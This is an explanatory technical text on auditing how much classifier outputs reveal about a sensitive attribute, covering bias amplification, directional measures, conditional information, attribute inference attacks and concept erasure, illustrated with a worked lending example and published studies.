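An auditor may want to set aside the part of the leakage that any accurate classifier would have. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early way to do this. It defines dataset leakage as how accurately an inference model can predict S from the true labels, and model leakage as how accurately such a model can predict S from the classifier's outputs. Bias amplification is model leakage minus dataset leakage.

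A direct subtraction would flatter inaccurate classifiers. Perfect knowledge of who would repay lets someone guess S with a balanced accuracy of 65%, but random mistakes weaken the association, so a careless lender would seem to leak less than the data. Wang and colleagues therefore flip true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the classifier, and measure dataset leakage on the result. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

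$$\text{bias amplification} = \text{model leakage} - \text{dataset leakage at accuracy } a.$$

They match on F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases found. The lending example uses accuracy, a, because it is simpler. Flipping a share 1 − a of the labels shrinks the gap between the groups from 0.3 to (2a − 1) × 0.3. The formula ½(1 + gap) then gives the leakage.

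| | Accuracy | Model leakage | Matched dataset leakage | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 75% | 80% | 57.5% | 22.5 points |
| Rule B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rule C | 73% | 90% | 56.9% | 33.1 points |
| Rule D | 80% | 59% | 59% | 0 |

After the adjustment, lender D shows no amplification, because its decisions reveal only as much as equally accurate labels would. Lender A still shows amplification, although rule A is the most accurate rule possible with postcodes alone. The baseline assumes that mistakes are random, but a real classifier's mistakes depend on its features. Lender A denies 200 northerners who would repay, and 160 of them belong to group 1. Positive amplification therefore shows that the errors are related to S, but not whether the lender could have avoided them. The comparison can also miss leakage, because a result at or below the baseline does not rule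 out leakage among people with the same label (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

Wang and colleagues applied their measure to two image classifiers. One identified objects in photographs of people from the COCO dataset, and the other identified activities in the imSitu dataset. Neither task involved predicting gender. The researchers also built balanced versions of the data, in which each object or activity appeared about equally often with men and with women.

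| Training data | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Matched dataset leakage | Bias amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Balancing the data nearly eliminated dataset leakage but barely changed amplification. The paper attributes the remaining amplification to unlabelled details in the images. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and appear more often with women than with men, a network may learn to associate children with cooking. It will then predict cooking more often for women, even if the training set has as many men cooking as women.

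Part of the measured amplification may come from a difference in data format. The researchers predicted gender from the networks' raw scores on one side of the comparison and from yes/no labels on the other. On Census, moving from labels to scores improved the inference of sex by 10 points, about as much as the whole amplification on COCO. The datasets are too different for this to be conclusive, but a fair comparison would use the same format on both sides.

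The measure is still in use. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) applies it at matched F1 to networks that classify images through human-readable concepts. The paper averages five runs because the random flips make the result vary.

### Directional measures

Leakage amplification summarizes how predictable S is from the output in a single number, but it does not show which group gains or which kind of error is responsible. A simpler alternative compares the gap between groups in decisions with the gap in true labels. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring of students who are learning English, splits the difference between these two gaps into the parts due to false positives and false negatives.

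The same calculation works for rule A. Approval rates differ by 60 points and repayment rates by 30, so the rule adds 30 points to the gap. Wrongful approvals make up 8% of group 0 and 2% of group 1, which contributes 6 points. Wrongful denials make up 32% of group 1 and 8% of group 0, which contributes the other 24. Most of the added gap therefore comes from denying creditworthy people in group 1.

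In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues used a related measure to study when classifiers widen such gaps. They created artificial groups by inverting some images, to control how strongly group and class were associated. Amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class, because the network could use the group as a shortcut. Their measure gives each pairing of group and class a sign, depending on whether the pairing is unusually common in the true labels. If the labels are balanced, no pairing is unusually common, and the terms cancel to zero regardless of what the classifier does. The measure would therefore miss the amplification that Wang and colleagues found in balanced data.

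Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, designed a measure that has a direction and also works on balanced data. Directional predictability amplification (DPA) trains one model to predict the classifier's output from S and another to predict the true labels from S, after random flips have matched the labels to the classifier's accuracy. If the two models' success rates are M and D, then

$$\text{DPA} = \frac{M-D}{M+D}.$$

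For rule A, someone who knows only an applicant's group can predict the decision 80% of the time and the flipped label 57.5% of the time, so DPA is 22.5/137.5, or 0.16. A version for the opposite direction applies to classifiers that also output a guess at S. The direction refers only to which variable the inference model starts from. DPA is positive for rule A even though the lender never uses S.

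Dividing by the sum keeps DPA between −1 and 1 and gives more weight to bias that a classifier introduces into clean data. An increase from 0 to 0.05 gives a DPA of 1, while an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 gives only 0.03. Tokas and colleagues report that DPA is less sensitive than leakage amplification to the choice of inference model.

A test of DPA used nine image networks trained on imSitu, ranked beforehand by how strongly an internal representation of gender influenced the predicted activity. On balanced data, DPA ranked all nine in the same order, and on the original data it swapped only one adjacent pair. Leakage amplification produced a very different order in both cases. The initial ranking is only one way to measure a network's reliance on gender, but it matches what auditors want to know better than predictability alone does.

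DPA adds up its results over all groups and outcomes, so an increase for women in one activity can hide a decrease for men in another. It is also poorly suited to decisions in which most people receive the same answer. In the paper's example, 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 25 women are hired. The hiring rate is 25% for both, yet DPA counts the data as biased because the four combinations of sex and outcome differ in size. If the success rate is plain accuracy, a model given each applicant's sex can predict "rejected" every time and be right for 75% of them, even though sex provides no information about the outcome. For hiring data of this kind, Tokas and colleagues themselves recommend the measure based on rates.

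## What the output adds once the features are known

Someone who holds the applicants' postcodes can guess their groups before seeing any decisions, so the decisions leak something new only if they improve that guess. For lenders A and B they did not, since guesses from postcodes and decisions together were 80% accurate, the same as guesses from postcodes alone. Accuracy is a coarse check for improvement, but mutual information gives an exact one.

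### Dividing the joint information

Let H(S) be the uncertainty about S in bits, and let H(S|X) be the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. The information that X and Ŷ carry together is the fall from H(S) to H(S|X,Ŷ). We can split that fall into two steps, learning X first and Ŷ afterwards:

$$I(S;X,\hat{Y}) = \left[H(S)-H(S\mid X)\right] + \left[H(S\mid X)-H(S\mid X,\hat{Y})\right] = I(S;X) + I(S;\hat{Y}\mid X).$$

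This is the chain rule for mutual information. The first term is the feature channel, and the second is the leakage beyond the features.

In the lending example, knowing the postcode reduces the uncertainty about S from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so the feature channel leaks 0.278 bits for all three lenders.

Lender C denies 400 people, all from group 1, so a denial leaves no uncertainty about the applicant's group. The 600 approved applicants include 100 from group 1 and 500 from group 0, which leaves 0.650 bits of uncertainty. The average over all applicants is 0.6 × 0.650 = 0.390 bits, so the decision alone removes 0.610 bits. For someone who already knows the postcode, the decision reveals every northerner's group and removes the remaining 0.722 bits. It removes nothing in the south, where lender C approves everyone. Half the applicants live in the north, so the decision removes 0.361 bits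 on average once the postcode is known.

| | Features, I(S;X) | Output, I(S;Ŷ) | Beyond the features, I(S;Ŷ\|X) | Joint, I(S;X,Ŷ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Rule B | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0.278 |
| Rule C | 0.278 | 0.610 | 0.361 | 0.639 |

The joint figure is the same for lenders A and B, as the joint accuracy was. The leakage beyond the features is positive for lender C but zero for lender A, even though lender A's denial rates are unequal. Lender A's decision repeats what the postcode already reveals, which information theorists call redundant information. A lender with a zero in this column may therefore still treat the groups unequally. An auditor has to look at the output by itself to find lender A's disparity.

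### Why calculations on the features add nothing

Lender A's zero is an instance of a general result. Suppose a classifier computes its output only from X, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. Among people with the same features, the chance of each output is then the same in both groups:

$$P(\hat{y}\mid x,s)=P(\hat{y}\mid x), \quad\text{so}\quad P(s,\hat{y}\mid x)=P(s\mid x)\,P(\hat{y}\mid x).$$

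Every logarithm in the formula for I(S;Ŷ|X) becomes log 1, so the sum is zero. The proof does not depend on how the classifier uses the features or how unfair the results are. *Theoretical Guarantees for Model Auditing with Finite Adversaries* (Diaz, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes audits with the same structure, a chain from S to the features to the output.

It also follows that I(S;Ŷ) is at most I(S;X), because Ŷ alone cannot be more informative about S than X and Ŷ together. This is the data-processing inequality, which means that no calculation on the features can increase the information they carry about S. Lender C's output carries 0.610 bits about S and the postcode carries only 0.278, so lender C must have used something besides the postcode.

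### When the output does add something

The proof fails if S can affect the output other than through the features in the auditor's copy. The simplest case is a classifier that takes S as an input, as under rule C.

A lender may also use features that the auditor lacks. Suppose that all 400 group 1 members in the north attended one school, and nobody else did. A lender could deny that school's former pupils and make the same decisions as lender C without recording anyone's group. An auditor with only the postcodes would measure 0.361 bits for both lenders. If the auditor obtained the school column, the leakage beyond the features would fall to zero for both, because school and postcode together reveal every northerner's group. A positive result therefore shows that the auditor's features do not fully explain the decisions, but it does not identify the missing input. Rounding can have the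 same effect on a smaller scale if the auditor sees income in bands while the classifier uses the exact figure.

An unseen feature has this effect only if it is related to S among people who look alike to the auditor. Lender D approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default, which requires better information than a postcode. In the north, 40% of each group would repay. If lender D's approval rates hold within each postcode, it approves 44% of both groups in the north and 74% of both in the south. Its leakage beyond the postcode is therefore zero, even though most of the information it uses is hidden from the auditor.

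Finally, a classifier may retain information about S from its training records. Suppose a lender trains a classifier on lender C's old decisions, using long application forms that do not mention group. If the classifier has memorised those records, it will repeat the old decision for each past applicant and so reveal the group of every northerner among them. S has then influenced the fitted classifier, so the proof no longer covers the past applicants when we average over the training sets the lender might have drawn. New applicants had no influence on the training, and the classifier's output for them depends only on their features.

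### A limit on the parity gap

Rule C also breaks a limit that an auditor can check without calculating any information. Anyone who holds X and a copy of the classifier can work out the decision and guess S from it. If the classifier uses only X, a guess based on the decision cannot be better than the best possible guess based on X. The best balanced accuracy from a yes/no decision is ½(1 + parity gap), so if b is the best balanced accuracy from X,

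$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\text{parity gap}) \le b, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \text{parity gap} \le 2b-1.$$

With postcodes, b is 80% and the limit is 60 percentage points. If a lender denies a share d_N of northerners and a share d_S of southerners, the two groups' denial rates are 0.8d_N + 0.2d_S and 0.2d_N + 0.8d_S. They differ by 0.6 × |d_N − d_S|, which is largest when the lender denies everyone in one postcode and nobody in the other. Lender A does this and reaches the limit. Lender C's gap is 80 points, more than any rule based on postcode alone could produce.

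The disparate impact certificate of Feldman and colleagues is the same inequality applied to the 80% rule. Suppose a lender approves a share β of group 1. To breach the rule, it must approve at least β/0.8 = 1.25β of group 0, which is a gap of at least β/4. If 2b − 1 is less than β/4, no classifier that uses only X can produce that gap. The balanced error is 1 − b, so the condition is

$$\text{balanced error} > \tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{\beta}{8}.$$

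This is the threshold of 50% minus one-eighth of group 1's approval rate.

The certificate assumes that the lender does not secretly use S. Feldman and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that secret use may be more plausible, but much harder to detect. A gap above the limit can reveal it, because either the assumption or the auditor's list of features must then be wrong. A gap below the limit does little to rule it out. If lender C denied only 200 of the 400 group 1 members in the north, its gap would be 40 points, well below the limit set by postcodes, even though it would still be choosing whom to deny by group.

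The certificate is also of little use when a lender approves very few people. As β approaches zero, the threshold approaches 50%, which no dataset can exceed because guessing already achieves a balanced error of 50%. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves that a decision can have a balanced error of 50% and still have disparate impact. For instance, a lender that approves one of the 500 people in group 0 and nobody in group 1 breaches the 80% rule, even though its decisions identify S with a balanced accuracy of only 50.1%. Feldman and colleagues suggest that an employer could exploit this by interviewing many members of the protected group whom it does not intend to hire, which lowers the group's selection rate.

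With many features, finding b is the hard part. An auditor's inference model gives only a lower estimate of b, so a parity gap may appear to exceed the limit just because the model is poor. Diaz and colleagues studied the closely related question of when one limited auditor's failure to infer S implies that nobody could succeed. For an auditor who uses a two-layer neural network, they bounded the difference between its measured loss and the lowest loss that any method could achieve. The bound tightens with more neurons and more records, and loosens if the ideal inference function is hard for such a network to approximate. They describe their bounds as loose but meaningful in some situations.

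### Estimating the added term

An auditor can estimate the leakage beyond the features with two inference models, one trained on X and the other on X and Ŷ. Both must return probabilities. For each person set aside for testing, the auditor records the probability that each model gives to the person's true group. The average of −log₂ of that probability is the model's log loss in bits. If p is the first model's probability and q is the second's, the estimate for n people is the difference between the two losses:

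$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log_2 q(s_i\mid x_i,\hat{y}_i)-\log_2 p(s_i\mid x_i)\right].$$

For lender C, the first model gives each northerner an 80% chance of belonging to group 1. Its loss is 0.322 bits for northerners in group 1 and 2.322 bits for the others, an average of 0.722. The second model predicts every northerner's group with certainty but does no better than the first for southerners, so its average loss is 0.361. The difference is 0.361 bits, as in the table.

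Comparing accuracies instead of losses can miss leakage. The milder version of rule C denies 200 of the 400 group 1 members in the north. The other 300 northerners are 200 people from group 1 and 100 from group 0, so the best guess for an approved northerner is still "group 1". Accuracy is 80% with or without the decisions, but adding them lowers the log loss by 0.085 bits, because the model that sees the decisions is certain about the people denied and less confident about the other northerners.

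*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of comparison to measure how much a language model's internal layers reveal about a word's part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals. Researchers had usually trained one model on the layer and another on the word, then subtracted the second score from the first. Applied to lender B, that subtraction would give 0 − 0.278 = −0.278 bits, as if seeing the decisions destroyed information. It penalises the output for lacking what the features already supply. Hewitt and colleagues avoid this by giving the word to both models. For the language model ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second. When both models also received the word, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between layers came from information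 that the word already contained.

The estimate will rarely be exactly zero, even when the true term is zero. A permutation test shows how large it could be by chance. The auditor shuffles the decisions among people with the same features, retrains the second model, and records the new difference in losses, doing this 999 times in total. If the real difference is larger than all the shuffled ones, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. For lender C, a typical shuffle would assign about 80 of the 400 northern denials to group 0, whereas the lender denied no one in that group.

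The auditor has to shuffle decisions within each postcode. Shuffling them across the whole town would also break the link between decision and postcode, so the test would no longer isolate what the decision adds. With dozens of features, hardly any two people match exactly. The auditor can instead fit a model of how decisions depend on the features and draw artificial decisions from it, but the test will be only as good as that model.

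### False alarms from weak inference models

The two-model estimate can be far above zero even for a classifier that uses only the auditor's features. Take the applicants who answer two yes/no questions, where group 1 is exactly the people who gave the same answer twice. Suppose a lender denies everyone whose answers match and approves everyone else. The answers determine S completely, so the decision adds nothing and the true term is zero. But if the auditor uses logistic regression, which adds up a separate contribution from each answer, the model cannot represent "the answers match". Its best prediction is 50% for everyone, a loss of 1 bit. With the decision as an additional input, it predicts S perfectly, so the estimated leakage beyond the features is 1 bit, the largest possible value.

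Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, provide the theory for this. They limit the observer to a family of models V and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any model f in the family can reach:

$$H_V(S\mid X)=\inf_{f\in V}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](S)\right].$$

Usable information is the fall in this uncertainty. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, calculation can create usable information, which the data-processing inequality rules out for mutual information. Their example is an encrypted message, which in principle carries as much information as the original text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the inequality, because processing adds no new information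 and only makes existing information easier to use. In the same way, the lender's decision makes information already in the features easier for the auditor's logistic regression to use.

The two-model procedure therefore estimates the usable version of the added term, as Hewitt and colleagues show for their own method. An attacker who can run only simple models does learn more from the lender's decisions, but a gain of this kind would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the lender used an extra input.

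One remedy is to use a more flexible inference model. If the estimate shrinks towards zero as the models improve, the decision probably helped because the weaker models couldn't extract the same information from the features. But flexible models need more data, and the formal guarantees are weak for small samples. The error bound of Xu and colleagues has two terms. The first grows with the flexibility of the model family, and the second depends only on the sample size and the range of the predicted probabilities. With 1,000 applicants, predictions kept between 1% and 99%, and 90% confidence, the second term alone is about 1 bit, as large as the whole uncertainty about S.

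The permutation test gives better protection if the auditor can match people exactly on their answers. Everyone who gave the same two answers received the same decision, so shuffling decisions within those groups changes nothing. The logistic regression therefore gains the same 1 bit from the shuffled decisions as from the real ones, and the test correctly shows no evidence of an extra input.

### What attackers gain from a trained classifier

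Attackers often know little about how S relates to other features in the population, and a trained classifier may supply that information. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much access to the classifier helps. They trained a neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone, with ethnicity among the inputs. The attacker knew the full records of 10,000 of those patients except for ethnicity, and had to pick the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. About 28% of patients were Hispanic, so about 28 of 100 random picks would be correct.

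They compared three attackers. One relied on imputation alone, using a model trained on other patients' complete records. The black-box attacker could also query the hospital network, and did so by entering each patient as Hispanic and noting the network's confidence in the correct procedure. The white-box attacker could read the network's internal activity, and used the ten neurons most strongly correlated with Hispanic ethnicity. The figures for the last two attackers combine this information with imputation.

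| Complete records the attacker held | Imputation | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

With 5,000 records, access to the network made no clear difference, since all three results were within the variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation did worse than picking at random, while the white-box attacker was right half the time. The black-box query contributed little at any size, and an attack using it without imputation was right 28% of the time, the same as chance. Jayaraman and Evans also tested earlier published attacks, three of which were less accurate in three of four settings than guessing the most common value for everyone.

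The white-box attacker's advantage with 50 records came mostly from what the network had learned from 50,000 patients about how ethnicity relates to the other features. The attacker could read off a pattern that 50 records were too few to show. There was little sign that the network had memorised particular patients. When the researchers removed an average of 39 especially exposed Hispanic patients from the training data and retrained the network, 23 of them remained exposed and 11 others became exposed.

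Differentially private training reduced the network's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30% but did not weaken the attack. Using the neurons alone, the attacker identified Hispanic patients with 49% precision among people in the training data and 48% among people outside it. Withholding your own record therefore does not protect you from this kind of inference. The black-box attacker gained little, so a hospital could reduce the risk by keeping the network's internals private.

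### Whose records are exposed

An average over 100 patients can hide a few for whom the network adds a lot to the attacker's inference. Even when the attacker held 5,000 records, Jayaraman and Evans found about 76 patients per run whom imputation rated unlikely to be Hispanic but whose neuron signal was strong, and about half of them were Hispanic.

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) looked for groups of people who are easier to attack. They studied classifiers that take S as an input, and attackers who know a person's other features and true label. The attacker queries the classifier once with each possible value of S and picks the value for which the prediction matches the true label, using the classifier's confidence to settle ties. A second version needs only the predicted labels. It collects the people for whom exactly one value of S gives the correct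 prediction, trains an inference model on them, and applies it to everyone else.

Both attacks worked better where S was more strongly correlated with the true label. In census data, the researchers varied the correlation between marital status and high income separately for men and women, and the sex with the stronger correlation was easier to attack. An attacker can find such groups without knowing anyone's marital status. If entering "married" instead of "single" strongly shifts the classifier's confidence in opposite directions for high and low earners, the classifier relies heavily on marital status in that group. The researchers measure this as the angle between two fitted lines, one for each income class.

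Attackers can then concentrate on the most exposed groups. The table shows how accurately each attacker guessed marital status in the Adult income data, both for everyone and for the tenth of people it ranked as easiest to guess using occupation, type of work, race and sex.

| | Everyone | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Label-only attack on the classifier | 70.6% | 86.8% |
| Imputation, data from the same population | 74.5% | 77.9% |
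| Imputation, data from a different population | 65.1% | 68.7% |

Kabir and colleagues argue that the last row is the realistic comparison, because an outsider rarely has data that closely match the training set. Against that baseline, the classifier helps attackers even when they target everyone. Better-informed imputation does better than the attack overall and does worse only in the selected tenth. The attack's advantage in that tenth also depends on how people are selected. When the attackers chose people by occupation alone, the attack reached 81.7% and better-informed imputation 81.5%.

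Kabir, Sultana and colleagues studied the vulnerability of individuals rather than groups in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?* (USENIX Security 2026). For each person, they found the training records with similar features and the same true label, and calculated the share with that person's value of S. They predicted that a person was vulnerable if this share exceeded the value's share of the whole dataset. The prediction matched the attack's success or failure for 88% to 99% of people, depending on the dataset and attack.

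This rule closely resembles imputation. With two equally common values of S, a person counts as vulnerable exactly when most of their neighbours share their value of S, which is also when a majority vote among the neighbours would guess it correctly. This suggests that attacks on a classifier mostly succeed on people whose attribute was already predictable from their features and label. Consistent with this, access to the classifier changed attack accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.3 percentage points across three datasets, compared with imputation from mismatched data.

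The researchers also tested whether the neighbours cause the exposure. For each of 100 people from the census data, they changed the neighbourhood to an equal mix of married and single people and retrained the classifier. The two attacks were then correct for 51 and 49 of the 100 people, compared with 66% and 70% across the unaltered dataset. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, so similar neighbours seem to be a cause of the exposure and not just a sign of it.

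Their defence trains several classifiers on subsets that balance vulnerable and other records for each value of S, and combines their predictions by vote. On all three datasets, this brought both attacks below imputation, even if the attacker noticed that the guesses were worse than chance and reversed them. It reduced the classifiers' accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Kabir and colleagues found that classifiers trained without S performed about as well as the defended ones. An organisation that does not need S as an input can therefore simply leave it out. An attacker could then no longer vary S in queries to the classifier, but imputation from the remaining features would work as well as before.

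## Separating what the true label already reveals

Even a lender's perfect predictions of repayment would reveal something about its applicants' groups, because 80% of group 0 would repay, compared with 50% of group 1. Bias amplification accounts for this by subtracting dataset leakage. An auditor can also directly measure what the output reveals about S among people with the same true label Y.

### What a perfect prediction reveals

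In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) use "fundamental leakage" to mean the success rate of the best guess at S from the true label alone. Dataset leakage, which is 65% in the lending example, estimates the same quantity before any adjustment for the classifier's accuracy.

Stadler and colleagues study services that receive a representation of each user's data instead of the data themselves. A representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the features, such as the activity of its last layer before the output. Since the user agrees to reveal Y, the researchers count only what a representation R adds to it. They set a limit γ and require, for every attribute S,

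$$\frac{P(\text{correct guess at } S \text{ from } R \text{ and } Y)}{P(\text{correct guess at } S \text{ from } Y)} \le 2^{\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0, the representation would reveal nothing beyond the label. They prove that no representation can meet a limit lower than its own usefulness, measured the same way, by how much R improves the best guess at Y. If R makes correct predictions of the label 15% more frequent, it also makes correct guesses of some attribute at least 15% more frequent, even for an attacker who already knows the label.

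The theorem assumes that every value of the label Y is possible for every combination of features, so learning someone's label rules out no combination. Stadler and colleagues show that the largest gain an attacker can get from R, over all possible attributes, is therefore the same whether or not the attacker knows the label. That gain is at least as large as the gain in predicting Y, because R can reveal Y only through the features.

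Postcodes satisfy the assumption, since some northerners repay and some southerners default. Someone who guesses "will repay" for everyone is right about 650 applicants, and someone who sees lender A's decisions can be right about 750, or 15% more. Postcode is the attribute that leaks most obviously. Someone who knows only the labels can guess 750 postcodes correctly, and someone who also sees lender A's decisions can guess 1,000, or 33% more.

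The assumption fails if the label is a fixed function of the features, as when the task is to check whether the income on a form exceeds a threshold. The service can then receive only the label and learn nothing else. The theorem also guarantees only that *some* attribute leaks, possibly one that nobody minds revealing. For example, Lender D's decisions satisfy equalised odds, so they reveal nothing about group beyond what the label reveals.

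In experiments on 13,143 photographs of faces, Stadler and colleagues trained networks to predict 12 attributes, such as whether a person was smiling. For every task, they found another attribute for which the attacker's gain beyond what the true label reveals was larger than the network's gain in predicting its task. They then retrained each network to hide the attribute it had leaked most. This reduced the leakage of that attribute, but each time they found another whose leakage still exceeded the network's gain.

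They also warn that fundamental leakage can itself be harmful. In these photographs, the label "attractive" has a −0.31 correlation with "male", so even a perfect prediction of attractiveness reveals something about sex.

### The imputation ceiling

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* turns the label baseline into a test for one named attribute. It distinguishes imputation, which here means guessing S from its association with Y, from conditional leakage, which is the leakage beyond the label. It measures the association as

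$$\beta = P(Y=1\mid S=1)-P(Y=1\mid S=0).$$

The best AUROC that anyone can get from the label alone is the imputation ceiling:

$$\text{imputation ceiling} = \tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{|\beta|}{2}.$$

In the lending example, β = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the ceiling is 0.65.

An AUROC above the ceiling proves leakage beyond the label. To see why, suppose that an output is independent of S among people with the same label, and compare a random member of group 1 with a random member of group 0. If they have the same label, each is equally likely to score higher. Only pairs with different labels can move the AUROC away from 0.5. The chance that only the group 1 member has Y = 1, minus the chance that only the group 0 member does, is β. If A is the chance that a person with Y = 1 scores above a person with Y = 0, then

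$$\text{AUROC}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\beta\left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Since A lies between 0 and 1, the AUROC cannot exceed ½ + |β|/2. Lender A's decisions have an AUROC of 0.80, so they must reveal more about S than repayment does.

An AUROC below the ceiling doesn't rule out leakage beyond what the true label reveals. Suppose lender E knows who would repay and wants equal approval rates with as few mistakes as possible. It approves everyone who would repay, plus 150 of the 250 people in group 1 who would default. That is 80% of each group, so the AUROC is 0.50. But everyone who receives a loan and then defaults belongs to group 1.

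A low AUROC can also come from a weak attacker. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026) trained a network to transmit a representation of a face from which the receiver could tell whether the person was smiling, but not the person's sex. The best guess at sex from the smile label alone was right 58.0% of the time, while their attacker, using the representation, was right 54.8% of the time. They concluded that the representation revealed no more about sex than the smile prediction did.

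However, the receiver computes the smile prediction from that same representation, and a second attacker who saw only the predictions was right 57.4% of the time. The first attacker could have computed the predictions and done as well, so its lower score shows that it missed available information. Eid and colleagues' method is designed to remove differences between the sexes within each label group, but this comparison cannot confirm that it does.

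### Comparing people with the same label

A more direct test measures the AUROC separately within each label group. The conditional AUROC is the average of these results, weighted by the number of pairs in which one person comes from each group:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{cond}}=\sum_{y} v_y\,\text{AUROC}_y,\qquad v_y=\frac{n_{y1}\,n_{y0}}{\sum_{u} n_{u1}\,n_{u0}}.$$

Here n_{y1} and n_{y0} are the numbers of people with label y in group 1 and group 0. There are 250 × 400 = 100,000 such pairs among people who would repay and 250 × 100 = 25,000 among people who would default, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

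Among people who would repay, lender A denies 64% of group 1 and 10% of group 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. Among people who would default, it denies 96% of group 1 and 60% of group 0, which gives 0.68. The weighted average of the two AUROCs is 0.752. The table assumes that lender B's coin falls evenly within each label group.

| | Overall AUROC (ceiling 0.65) | Conditional AUROC | Leakage beyond the label, I(S;Ŷ\|Y) |
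|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 0.80 | 0.752 | 0.205 bits |
| Rule B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rule C | 0.90 | 0.852 | 0.541 bits |
| Rule D | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rule E | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.102 bits |

Lender D has a higher overall AUROC than lender E, but only lender E leaks anything beyond the label. Lender E's average of 0.56 also combines 0.50 among people who would repay with 0.80 among people who would default. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore recommends reporting each label group separately. As with tests of the features, an AUROC of 0.50 in every group may show only that one attacker failed.

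### Why an output cannot satisfy both kinds of independence

Lender E's decisions are independent of S overall, and lender D's are independent of S among people with the same label. No lender whose decisions help predict repayment could meet both conditions. For yes/no decisions, this follows from the earlier formula for the parity gap under equalised odds, and the argument extends to scores and representations.

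Take any set of output values, and let h₁ and h₀ be the shares of people with Y = 1 and Y = 0 whose output falls in it. If the output is independent of S within each label group, the share of group s whose output falls in the set is

$$h_0+P(Y=1\mid S=s)\,(h_1-h_0).$$

The two groups therefore differ by β(h₁ − h₀). If the output is also independent of S overall, this difference must be zero for every set of values. So if β is not zero, h₁ must equal h₀ for every set. The output then has the same distribution whatever the label, so it cannot help predict the label.

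The proof works only for a label with two values. Suppose applicants repay on time, late or never, in the proportions 30%, 40% and 30% in group 1 and 40%, 20% and 40% in group 0. A lender that approves everyone who repays on time, half of those who repay late and none of those who never repay treats people with the same label alike and approves 50% of each group.

If β is zero, an output that is independent of S within each label group is also independent of S overall, but the reverse is not always true. For instance, suppose S and Y are unrelated and each has two equally common values. An output that shows only whether they match reveals nothing about S by itself, but anyone who also knows Y can work out S exactly.

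### Chest tubes in hospital radiographs

The main experiment in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows how this conflict affects hospitals that share medical data. Instead of images, some hospitals share embeddings, the representations that a large pretrained model computes from the images. The experiment used 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The label was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. The sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment because doctors insert it to drain the air.

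Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 (88%) show a pneumothorax, compared with 1,943 (11%) of the 17,814 without a tube. These rates give β = 0.77 and a ceiling of 0.886.

The researchers computed embeddings with RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, and applied a standard erasure method that *LEACE* (2023) introduced. LEACE changes the embeddings as little as possible while giving the two groups the same average embedding. Afterward, no linear model (one that adds up weighted entries of the embedding) can predict S better than a constant guess on the data used to fit LEACE, but nonlinear models may still do so.

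The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network, trained on erased embeddings labeled with each patient's tube status and tested on other patients. For the conditional AUROC, they were also given the diagnosis. The table includes a second erasure method, TC-LEACE, which the paper proposes.

| | Original embeddings | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, overall AUROC (ceiling 0.886) | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
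| Chest tube, conditional AUROC | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker still reaches an AUROC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, with a 95% interval of 0.744 to 0.797. The researchers had set 0.578 as the most that chance was likely to produce. The embeddings would still pass two common audits. On the fitting data, a linear model predicting tubes has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, but LEACE guarantees this result, so it is not evidence about new patients. The overall attack reaches 0.804, which is below the ceiling.

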